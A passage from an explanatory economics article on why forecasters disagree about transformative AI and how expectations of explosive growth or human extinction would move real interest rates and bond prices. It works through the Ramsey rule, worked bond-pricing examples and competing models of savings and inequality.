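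But weak evidence can't explain the whole tournament result. If both groups had seen the same arguments and agreed on how strong they were, their odds should have changed by the same factor. The superforecasters roughly halved their odds. The same change would have taken the experts' median from 25% to about 14%, but it stayed at 25%. A median can stay the same while individual forecasts change, and people like round numbers such as 25%, but the groups probably also disagreed about how strong the arguments were.

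### Careers, incentives and definitions

The two groups may have started with different beliefs because people choose careers that fit what they already think. In Fortune (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, suggested this as a reason for the wide gap between academics and AI company leaders, since someone who thinks AI will change everything is more likely to work on it. The climate questions fit this explanation, because experts in that field were also more hopeful about their own technology than superforecasters were. But self-selection doesn't explain why the two groups stayed so far apart, unless the same attitudes also affect how people judge arguments.

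Incentives could bias both sides. May says in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that company heads benefit enormously if the public believes their predictions, and that critics whose livelihoods AI threatens accept poor arguments against it. Such a bias fits the direction of the company heads' errors, though Todd found those errors small. Incentives are a less convincing explanation for the disagreement in the tournament, where participants had a reason to understand the other side and much less to gain from hype.

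Much of the disagreement over AGI dates comes from different definitions, which also affect broader arguments. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Daron Acemoglu complains that people confuse goal-driven, autonomous behaviour with intelligence, and suggests that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. Two people could agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. The tournament's growth question is much less open to such disputes, because the answer depends on whether world output grows by more than 15% in a year.

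AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful about settling the dispute. It traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions, each of which implies predictions that people can already test. This is compatible with the weak-arguments explanation. If the tests are good, their results should change people's minds in a way that more debate wouldn't.

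### What changed people's minds in 2026?

People did change their minds, mostly because of what they saw AI do. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his year-old claim that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but the rankings are public.

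These cases support the idea that observations can change people's minds more than arguments do. Karpathy dropped a view after a few weeks with a new tool, when 80 hours of debate might well not have changed it. But the cases are a biased sample, because people who change their minds are more likely to write about their views than people who don't.

A forecaster can review a lot of evidence and change their timeline only modestly. In July, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, went through the year's news and shortened his timeline to AGI by about one year. Useful agents had arrived earlier and revenue had grown faster than he expected, but AI was still bad at messy tasks such as running a small business. Nobody outside the companies knew how much training on tasks with checkable answers would improve performance on tasks without them. Wiblin also thought AI had achieved less in mathematics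 than he'd expected. Less than four months later, Todd's review reported that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

Views on growth have moved much less than views on AI's abilities. Moll and Imas think the explosion in abilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem as an example, but they still don't expect double-digit growth soon. This is reasonable if they believe bottlenecks are severe. A mathematical proof is about as likely in a world with severe bottlenecks as in one without them, so it barely changes the odds of explosive growth.

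Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament, expected the average participant in Karger and colleagues' survey of economic forecasts to predict less impact from AI than he did. He writes in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* that the size of the disagreement still shocked him. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Another asks what share of people in rich countries will be working or looking for work, which bears much more directly on the dispute about growth than any benchmark score does.

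## Why would expecting transformative AI raise interest rates?

Forecasters can disagree about AI for years with little consequence to themselves, but someone who lends money for thirty years has to accept a particular interest rate. Basil Halperin said in the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* that a debate with his friend Leopold Aschenbrenner inspired the idea of inferring AI timelines from those rates. Halperin's paper with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish covers the two cases introduced earlier, growth above 30% a year and human extinction.

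Both cases work through consumption smoothing, people's wish to spread their spending over time. Suppose Maria earns $50,000 this year and learns that she will earn $500,000 next year. She has no reason to save now and might well borrow, because an extra $1,000 means much more to her this year than next. She would also have no reason to save if she expected everyone to be dead next year. When many people save less and borrow more, the real interest rate rises.

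Chow and colleagues point out that expectations of transformative AI will raise interest rates even if households never look ahead, as long as investors in financial markets do.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists summarise this reasoning in a formula called the Ramsey rule. To derive it, suppose that Maria can either spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at the real interest rate *r*. If she is already saving the right amount, both options are worth the same to her, because if one were worth more, she would gain by doing more of it.

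Lending turns her dollar into e^*r* dollars, with interest added continuously. But three things make a dollar next year worth less to her than a dollar today:

1. She is impatient. If she discounts the future at a rate ρ, next year's dollar loses value by a factor of e^(−ρ).
2. She might not be alive to spend it. A yearly risk of death δ lowers its value by a factor of e^(−δ).
3. She expects to be richer. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth 1/*C*^θ to someone who spends *C*. If her spending grows at a rate *g*, next year's dollar loses value by a factor of e^(−θ*g*).

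The two options are worth the same when the gain from interest exactly offsets these losses:

e^*r* × e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × e^(−θ*g*) = 1

The exponents then have to add up to zero, which gives

*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ

The weight on smoothing, θ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With θ = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and with θ = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. The risk δ has to be a risk to everybody. If only Maria is likely to die, she will save less, but one person can't move the interest rate of a whole economy. (Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ, and they write θ as σ in their 2023 post but as 1/σ in the paper.)

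With ρ = 1%, θ = 1, ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate becomes 31%. If growth stays at 2% but humanity has a 10% risk of extinction each year, the rate is 13%. For comparison, Chow and colleagues found no real rate above 5% in their data.

The rule assumes that everyone knows the future and that one typical household can represent all households. Chow and colleagues show that its main result still holds in models where people can't insure themselves against losing income, and in models where young and old generations trade with each other. But in some models, growth doesn't raise rates. This can happen if people keep valuing an extra dollar highly however rich they get, for example because AI leads to very appealing new things to buy, or if AI also makes incomes much less certain.

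### Companies want to borrow more too

Interest rates also depend on how much companies want to borrow. A company will borrow to buy a machine if the machine earns more than the loan costs. If a $100 machine earns $8 a year after wear and tear, the company can afford to pay up to 8% interest. If AI raises those earnings to $15 a year, the company can afford up to 15%, and so can its competitors. They all want the same limited savings, so the rate rises until some of them decide not to borrow.

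In the introductory economic model that Halperin described to the Mercatus Center, savers will lend any amount at the rate given by the Ramsey rule, so higher demand for loans increases lending but not the rate. More realistically, savers will lend more only at a higher rate, so demand raises the rate too. Halperin's example was a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued to pay for data centres. He thought such borrowing was probably already raising rates.

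Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, predicted in a February speech that companies would invest heavily to use AI while households would save less because they expected higher wages. Both changes would push interest rates up. Barr had already raised his long-term estimate of r* "modestly because of higher productivity". *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes the speech and also cites a 2025 analysis by the economist Lukasz Rachel, in which an AI boom raises r* mainly because companies want more capital. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly argues that rates would be high because the world would need money to produce chips and electricity for AI, and then everything that AI makes possible.

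Borrowing to invest in AI raises rates only when people expect good outcomes, since people who expect AI to kill them have no reason to build data centres. It can also raise rates when the borrowers are wrong. If AI companies borrow a trillion dollars for data centres that turn out to be useless, they still compete for savings while they are building. High real rates could therefore mean that lenders expect to be much richer, or only that technology companies are spending a lot.

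### Why a 50% chance has much less than half the effect

Nobody is certain about AI, and uncertainty changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose that 30% growth is certain to begin ten years from now. The yearly rate is 3% for the first ten years and 31% for the next twenty, so the rate on a thirty-year bond is the average over its life:

(10 × 3% + 20 × 31%) / 30 = 21.7%

If explosive growth has only a 50% chance of happening, the price investors will pay for the bond is an average of what its payment is worth to them in each future. The interest rate follows from that price, so it isn't simply the midpoint between 3% and 21.7% (about 12.3%).

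A bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth $40.66 today if growth stays ordinary. (This is slightly less than the $41.20 calculated earlier for a 3% bond because interest here compounds continuously.) If explosive growth begins after ten years, the buyer will be nearly 500 times richer by the time the bond pays out. An extra $100 will hardly matter by then, so the bond is worth only 15 cents today. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the bond's price is the average of its values under each, $20.40, which implies an interest rate of 5.3%.

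| Chance that 30% growth begins after ten years | Price today of $100 in thirty years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 80% | $8.25 | 8.3% |
| 95% | $2.18 | 12.8% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

Even investors who were 95% sure would accept 12.8%, because the bond would still be quite valuable in the 5% chance that nothing dramatic happens. A 20% chance adds only 0.7 percentage points, an increase that changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide.

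There is a limit to how much any such belief can raise the rate. The worst that explosive growth or extinction can do to a bond is make its payment worthless. So if the chance of such an outcome is *p*, the price can't fall by more than a share *p*, and for a bond with *h* years to run

largest possible rise in the rate = ln(1 / (1 − *p*)) / *h*

A 50% chance of transformative AI can raise the yield on a thirty-year bond by at most 2.3 percentage points, whether AI brings growth of 30%, growth of 300% or the end of the world. On a ten-year bond, the limit is 6.9 points.

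### Which bonds test short timelines?

A thirty-year bond is a poor test of the claim that AI will transform the economy within a few years, because the limit is higher for shorter bonds. The table below compares bonds of four lengths under the same assumptions as before (ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and ordinary growth of 2%).

| Belief about 30% growth | 5-year rate | 10-year rate | 20-year rate | 30-year rate |
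|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance, beginning after 3 years | 7.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 20% chance, beginning after 3 years | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 50% chance, beginning after 10 years | 3.0% | 3.0% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| 20% chance, beginning after 10 years | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The thirty-year rate is almost the same whether explosive growth might begin in three years or in ten, but the ten-year rate is 8.6% in the first case and 3% in the second. Bonds with five to ten years left are therefore the best test of short timelines, while thirty-year bonds are better for testing whether investors expect explosive growth within a generation. Bonds that mature within two or three years can't test a forecast like the one in the top row, because they pay out before the growth starts. Their rates also depend heavily on central bank policy.

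The same is true of extinction. A one-off 10% risk of extinction in the coming year would add about 10.5 points to a one-year rate and 1.1 points to a ten-year rate, but only 0.35 points to a thirty-year rate.

Even a ten-year bond tests predictions that growth will speed up soon, not predictions about AI's abilities alone. In a related point about how suddenly AI improves, Chow and colleagues say the argument holds whether growth picks up before or after advanced AI arrives, as long as people will be much richer before the bond matures.

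### The 2023 calculation

In their original post, Chow and colleagues mostly used thirty-year rates, and some of their numbers are far above 5.3%. They assumed that transformative AI had some chance of arriving each year. If it arrived, they assumed an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone would die. Without it, they assumed growth of 1.8% and a real interest rate of 2.8%.

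| Belief in January 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032, and the same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027, and the same yearly chance afterwards | 13.0 points |

Most of the effect in the last figure comes from assuming "the same yearly chance afterwards", so the figure is a much weaker test of five-year timelines than it appears. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in each five-year period until it arrives, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after thirty years is 1 in 64. The calculation therefore applies to investors who are 98% sure of transformative AI by the early 2050s. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and would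 otherwise not arrive for decades, would have expected a rise of at most 2.3 points.

The chance that AI goes badly has surprisingly little effect on interest rates. When Chow and colleagues raised it from 0% to 100% under Cotra's forecast, the thirty-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Explosive growth already makes a distant payment nearly worthless, so extinction can't lower its value much further. This makes rates useful for inferring timelines, because people disagree about whether AI will be safe at least as much as about when it will arrive. Share prices are less useful for this, because safe AI might raise them and extinction would wipe them out.

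### Do growth and real rates move together?

If the Ramsey rule is roughly right, countries and periods with higher expected growth should have higher real rates. Chow and colleagues first tested this using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with each country's data starting between 1985 and 1999. They compared the real rate at the end of each year with economic growth over the next ten years, and over the next fifteen and twenty years where the bonds allowed it. Higher real rates went with higher growth afterwards.

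The charts contain less evidence than they seem to. Consecutive points share nine of their ten years of growth. Up to 2022, the four countries together have fewer than a dozen separate decades of data, and their economies tend to rise and fall together. Over the same period, populations aged and grew more slowly, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates without either affecting the other. Chow and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems. They calculated that the American ten-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, but added that this meant taking the relationship "far too seriously".

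Chow and colleagues' better evidence comes from forecasts made at the time. They tested whether real rates rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth. The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters and has collected ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. For countries with inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues took the real rate directly from the bonds. For the larger sample, they subtracted forecast inflation from the ordinary bond rate. They also tried to remove the part of each rate that compensates lenders for the risk of government default.

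In the November 2023 version of Chow and colleagues' paper, higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates in all twelve comparisons that used changes in forecasts, and the relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level in eleven. On average, real rates were about half a percentage point higher for each extra point of expected growth. They also planned a test using patents. News of an important patent should make people expect more growth, and since interest rates don't cause the invention, a rise in rates afterwards would be better evidence that expected growth raises rates. But that section of the 2023 version is a placeholder without results. Andrews and Farboodi write that in the June 2026 version, medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries.

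If half a point is the right estimate for θ, the interest rate when 30% growth is certain is about 17% instead of 31%, which is still very high. When growth is uncertain, the smaller θ makes almost no difference. With a 50% chance of explosive growth after ten years, the thirty-year rate rises by 2.1 points instead of 2.3, because a payment thirty years away is still nearly worthless to people who have become that rich.

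A more serious weakness is that growth forecasts explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in the changes in real rates that Chow and colleagues studied. To exclude unreliable data, they also dropped observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although most of the results remained significant with them included. The evidence is therefore about small changes in ordinary growth, and applying it to a jump in growth from 2% to 30% relies on the theory. Chow and colleagues reply that such a large change should outweigh everything else that affects rates. This is reasonable if explosive growth is nearly certain, but not if there is a 20% chance of it, which adds less than a percentage point to the thirty-year rate.

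### Why earlier studies found little

Several earlier studies found only a modest link between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. Andrews and Farboodi cite, among others, James Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019), and Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues (2024). They attribute the difference partly to the earlier studies' use of shorter-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

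Short-term rates are a misleading guide to how expected growth affects interest rates, because central banks move them. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, it slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth for a year or two. Over ten years or more this effect should fade, and higher expected growth should raise rates. A study that mixes short-term and long-term rates could easily find no relationship between growth and rates.

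The other difficulty is estimating expected inflation, which most earlier researchers did from past inflation. American prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September 2023, so a simple method of this kind would have given a forecast of roughly the same rate. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The method would have put the real rate about a percentage point too low, an error that is large compared with most differences in expected growth between rich countries.

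Default risk causes similar errors in very old data. One long historical series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic Wars. Chow and colleagues suspect that this was because lenders feared they wouldn't be repaid, not because they expected faster economic growth.

These are good reasons to prefer data from inflation-linked bonds, but such bonds have existed for only a few decades, and the United States first issued them in 1997. The older studies cover many more booms and slumps, but their measurements are worse. The newer data are probably better evidence that growth has some effect on long-term rates, but they leave the size of that effect quite uncertain.

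### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody has measured how extinction risk affects interest rates, because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues instead collected studies of how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes:

- In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment greatly increased life expectancy. People who lived near places that offered it early saved more and spent more on education.
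- Also in Malawi, researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy what it really was. They then invested more in farming and livestock.
- Huntington's disease lowers life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- In the United States, people who were pessimistic about how long they would live saved less, even after researchers accounted for differences in income, education and attitudes to risk.
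- In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953. Each extra year of life expectancy led to about 3% more years of education.

The Malawi and Sri Lanka studies are the most persuasive because something outside people's control changed how long they could expect to live. But they looked at education and cattle, and the results may not carry over to bonds. A degree is useless after its owner dies, whereas children can inherit a bond, so people might cut back on education long before they stop buying bonds. Extinction would leave no heirs, so it could affect saving more than an ordinary risk of death does.

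The threat of nuclear war seems a closer comparison, but Chow and colleagues' accounts of the evidence conflict. They wrote in January 2023 that people who feared nuclear war had saved less, but in the November version of the paper they described some of the main studies as finding that people saved more. The comparison is also imperfect because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might badly need their savings. Economists generally expect the danger of a survivable disaster to make people save more, which lowers interest rates.

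People who think humanity may soon go extinct have less reason to save, because neither savings nor debts will matter if everyone dies. They still have reason not to borrow recklessly, since they will need their savings and have to repay their debts if humanity survives. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and who otherwise expects the same income. If that person borrows $10 at 0% interest, the expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100%.

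The objection is stronger as a claim about psychology, because a warning about AI is vague and controversial, whereas a gene test gives someone a definite result about their own life. Most people who worry about AI probably still pay into their pensions. Interest rates could rise anyway, because they also depend on large investors. But those investors would have to act on their expectations about AI too, and no existing study shows that they would.

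### Long timelines or mispriced markets

At the end of 2022, the American thirty-year real rate was 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power over half a century. Chow and colleagues concluded from such low rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were underestimating it. They thought investors were more likely to be right, and that people with short timelines should therefore probably lengthen them. But they also said people should use their argument as only one of several when forecasting AI.

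Judging by their own numbers, the choice between long timelines and mispriced markets seems too narrow. Without any AI, their model predicted a thirty-year rate of 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%. They attributed this 1.2-point gap to the model's simplicity and argued that the rise caused by AI was more informative than the level. But a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have raised the rate by only 1.1 points. Investors could have held that belief in 2022 without obviously affecting the thirty-year rate, so low rates were weak evidence against it.

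If investors expected explosive growth soon, that would be much easier to see in interest rates. In the worked example, a 50% chance that explosive growth begins in three years raises the ten-year rate by 5.6 percentage points, but the actual ten-year rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Either investors thought such growth was unlikely, or the theory greatly overstates how they would respond to it.

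Bond investors in 2022 may well have underestimated how fast AI would improve, as most forecasters did. But the payoff from their bonds depends on the economy, and explosive growth hasn't begun, so the investors who accepted low rates haven't yet been wrong about growth.

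## Could expecting transformative AI lower interest rates instead?

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written two papers on what interest rates should do if people expect transformative AI. In the first, the one-year real rate rises to between 10% and 16%. In the second, economic growth speeds up from 2% to 11% a year and the safe real rate falls to almost zero. *AI could send interest rates higher*, a July 2026 newsletter article from The Breakdown, quotes him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". He doesn't regard the second as a correction of the first.

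The Ramsey rule treats the whole population as one household, so the people who buy bonds get richer at the same rate as the economy. Maresca drops this assumption in both papers. In the models, AI takes over human work, and the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever owns the AI. Households expect this and try to prepare for it. Whether rates rise or fall depends mainly on which assets they can buy.

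### A race to own capital

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, lets every household buy capital, meaning a stake in the economy's machines and buildings. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces every human worker. The total amount of labour stays the same, but households now own it in proportion to

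(household's capital / average capital)^λ

With λ = 0, everyone gets an equal share of AI labour, as if each worker received one AI replacement. The one-year rate is then about 3%, and the model is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. With λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer on the day AI arrives gets 10% more AI labour, and the rate rises to 10–16%. With λ = 4, the same household gets about 46% more AI labour, and the rate is higher still.

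A rush to save would raise interest rates because only capital counts toward a household's share of future AI wages, and a household that lends its money for a year can't use it to buy capital. Suppose that all future AI wages are worth ten times as much as the existing capital, which is roughly what Maresca's other assumptions imply. Then $100 of capital brings a claim on $1,000 of AI wages if AI arrives. If there is a 1% chance of that in the coming year, the claim is worth about $10 on average. Capital also earns an ordinary return of about 3%, so nobody will lend $100 for a year for less than about $13 in interest.

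Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma. Each household cuts its spending to get ahead of the others, but since they all do it, nobody gets ahead and everyone consumes less.

The result depends on AI labour being in fixed supply. Maresca suggests that a later model could let people add to it by investing, as they do with machines. If latecomers could buy more chips, being rich when transformative AI arrives would matter less, and people would have less reason to race for wealth beforehand. The model also assumes that every household shares the timelines of Ajeya Cotra or of Metaculus forecasters, although Maresca thinks most households probably expect the economy to carry on as usual. Few people may therefore have a reason to race yet, so real rates of about 3% don't refute the theory.

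### Savers who can buy only bonds

In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca models workers who depend on their wages and have no access to risky investments. They can't buy a share of the AI that may replace them, so they put more money into safe bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers the safe rate. In the model, the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%, and yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

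In the first paper, a bond is therefore a poor substitute for capital that anyone can buy, whereas in the second it's the only protection some people can get.

The Ramsey rule can still give the right answer if *g* is the growth in bond buyers' own spending. Suppose workers account for 60% of the economy's spending and expect theirs to shrink by 1% a year, while owners account for the other 40% and expect theirs to grow by 29%. Total spending initially grows by 11% (0.6 × (−1%) + 0.4 × 29%). With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, workers are willing to lend at a real rate of zero, whereas the rate would be 12% if everyone's spending grew by 11%.

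But the same calculation gives the owners a rate of 30%, so they should want to borrow from the workers at any lower rate. If they borrowed freely, they would push the rate up until the workers' savings ran out. A near-zero rate therefore requires something to limit their borrowing, most plausibly risk, since an owner who borrows heavily to buy AI shares could lose everything in a crash. But an equity premium above 20% is a large reward for taking that risk, and AI companies are already selling bonds to pay for data centres. Every extra safe bond that companies or wealthy investors issue makes a near-zero rate harder to sustain.

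It's also doubtful that anxious workers set the price of Treasuries. People with few savings own few bonds, and many workers with larger savings own shares through their pensions. Those workers could insure against losing their wages by buying more shares in AI companies. Workers can save heavily only while they still have wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites work by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff showing that displaced workers may save less because they have less income. They might even have to sell their bonds to cover living expenses.

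Maresca's second paper shows that fast growth and low safe rates can occur together. This requires many people who fear for their wages, can't or won't buy shares, and together hold much of the economy's savings. It also requires that owners don't borrow enough to offset those people's saving.

### Rich owners who save more

The people who gain from AI could also bring rates down. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who value wealth for its own sake and want to save more as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate settles at

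*r* = ρ / (1 + κ*W*)

where *W* is the owners' wealth and κ is how much they value being wealthy. With the paper's illustrative values of 7% for ρ and 1 for κ, the rate is 3.5% if *W* is 1 and 1.75% if *W* is 3. These units are arbitrary, and Caballero doesn't offer the numbers as estimates.

There is some evidence that saving by the rich lowers interest rates. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* describes research by Ludwig Straub and colleagues, who found that rich Americans put much of their savings into company shares. These companies have more cash than they need and put some of it into government bonds, which makes borrowing cheaper.

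However, in Caballero's model the low interest rate comes only after companies have built a great deal of AI capital. The economy has two stable long-run states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot, and it moves from the first to the second only if investors are too optimistic and overprice shares for a time. The high share prices lead companies to invest heavily, which raises interest rates. The optimism fades when the unusually high returns investors expected don't appear. If companies have built enough AI capital by then, the economy continues to the high-capital state and rates fall below where they started. If they haven't, share prices crash and the economy returns to the low-capital state.

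An investor who foresaw a successful boom might accept a lower rate on a long bond straight away. Suppose the short-term real rate will be 5% for five years while companies build, then 2% for the next twenty-five. The average over thirty years is 2.5%, below the 3% that might prevail in an ordinary economy. The investors in Caballero's model instead treat their present optimism as permanent, and Caballero lists high long-term rates among the features of the current boom that the model can explain. The paper is therefore mostly about how having AI affects rates. Caballero agrees with Chow and colleagues that *expecting* AI raises rates, though for different reasons.

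Workers in Caballero's model also have no reason to panic and start the rush into bonds that Maresca describes. Their share of income falls, but their wages never do, because companies buy more ordinary equipment for people to work with as they install AI.

Rich owners may also save less than the theory requires. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, Horwich (2026) writes that one of the forces now pushing rates up is extra spending by people who have become wealthier. Investment in data centres also pushes rates up, although weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now.

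### Saving in case things go badly

People also save because they don't know what will happen to them. This *precautionary saving* adds a negative term to the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ − ½θ²σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth in spending, which measures how unpredictable that growth is. The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of other years' and follows a bell curve around its average, *g*. With θ = 1, the new term is only 0.02 percentage points if σ is 2%, but 2 points if σ is 20%.

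Chow and colleagues set this term to zero when they calculated that a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates from 3% to 31%, because they assumed people knew the growth rate with certainty. Cancelling out the whole rise in rates would take a σ of about 75% with θ = 1, or 43% with θ = 3. If growth rose only from 2% to 5%, it would take a σ of about 24% with θ = 1, or 14% with θ = 3.

The earlier example of a 50% chance of explosive growth already included this effect of uncertainty, which is why the thirty-year rate rose only to 5.3%. Uncertainty made the rise smaller but didn't cause a fall. Rates can fall below their ordinary level only if people think AI might leave them poorer than they would have been without it.

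Suppose that in ten years' time, AI will have either multiplied a typical saver's spending by ten or cut it in half. Without AI, the saver's spending would grow by 2% a year and the real rate would be 3%. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the ten-year rate depends on the chance of the bad outcome as follows:

| Chance that spending halves | Average spending after ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
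| 0% | 10 times today's | 24.0% |
| 20% | 8.1 times | 8.3% |
| 38% | 6.4 times | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3 times | 0.5% |

In the last row, the saver expects to be more than five times richer on average but will lend at an interest rate close to zero. An extra dollar is worth twenty times as much in the bad outcome as in the good one, so the bad outcome largely determines what the saver will pay for a bond. But AI lowers the rate only if the chance of the bad outcome is above about 38%. The threshold is lower for people who care more about avoiding poverty, about 17% with θ = 2.

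PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?* makes a less extreme version of this argument. PIMCO is a large bond investor, so it benefits if its clients expect bond prices to rise. It accepts that AI may raise growth in the long run but thinks the fear of losing jobs could make households save more in the meantime. In the late 1990s, by contrast, it says new technology mostly made workers more productive, and many of them earned more. PIMCO takes current share prices as a sign that a smaller group will receive most of the gains from AI.

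In a model by Wachter and Wachter (2026), uncertainty about growth offsets most of the effect of faster growth on the safe interest rate, even without a fall in anyone's income. They infer how useful companies expect AI to be from investment by five large technology firms, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The model includes occasional AI booms that multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. Long-run growth averages roughly 7% a year but is very uncertain. If 7% growth were certain, the simple Ramsey rule with θ = 1 would put the safe rate about five percentage points higher than with 2% growth. In the model, the safe rate rises by only about half a point.

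That is still a rise. Andrews and Farboodi also found that changes in uncertainty about growth didn't appear to explain why yields fell around AI model releases. But they used a model with one typical household, so their test provides little evidence about workers who expect to lose out while the economy as a whole gains.

### Bonds that become safer

A government bond's yield also depends on how much investors trust the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that faster growth would improve those finances so much that good news about AI should lower Treasury yields.

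According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the US government loses $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect. Tax revenue rises with incomes, while the cost of programmes such as Medicare depends more on how many people turn 65.

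Kung and his colleagues value the national debt as a claim on all future budget surpluses before interest payments. Under official projections, the next thirty years of that claim are worth −$12.5 trillion because the government keeps running deficits. The debt's market value is $32.1 trillion, so the years after that must be worth $44.6 trillion. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the thirty-year value to −$11.2 trillion and barely changes the later value, so the debt is worth $1.3 trillion, or 4%, more. An extra half a point adds $6.5 trillion and leaves debt in 2055 at about 124% of GDP instead of 172%.

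They calculate that nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced in the extra 0.1 points of growth. This fits a 4% gain on debt with an average life of roughly six years. But the size of the effect is less believable than its direction, because their figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the post they give the fall as 101 basis points, and they put the elasticity of tax revenue (the percentage by which it rises when GDP rises by 1%) at 1.07 in one place and 1.53 in another.

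The larger figure consists of 39 basis points from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower *term premium* (the extra yield investors want for tying up their money for a long time) and 17 from investors paying more for the convenience of holding Treasuries. Lower expected inflation reduces nominal yields but not real ones, so it can't explain a fall in TIPS yields.

This channel can operate even if the Ramsey rule holds. Kung and his colleagues assume that in the long run real rates rise about one for one with growth, but they find that safer public finances outweigh this. If rates didn't rise at all, the extra 0.1 points of growth would add $2.5 trillion to the debt's value instead of $1.3 trillion. Their result is plausible for small changes in growth but can't be extended to explosive growth, because better public finances can remove only the compensation for risk that is already in the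 yield. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of explosive growth starting in three years added 5.6 points to the ten-year rate, which is probably much more than all of that compensation.

Politicians could also use the gains for tax cuts or new spending before bondholders benefit. After the surpluses of the late 1990s, Congress passed large tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. PIMCO says the theory leaves out extra spending on transfers, and a government whose voters were losing their jobs to AI would surely face pressure to spend more on them. Tax revenue might not grow as fast as it did in the past. The official rules of thumb assume ordinary growth, in which rising incomes push households into higher tax brackets. If AI moved income from wages to lightly taxed capital gains, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy.

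### Will an extra dollar still be worth having?

The Ramsey rule assumes that people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (January 2025), argues that AI could change this by making the things people buy much better. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and better. If a dollar buys far more enjoyment in ten years than it does now, people have a reason to save it.

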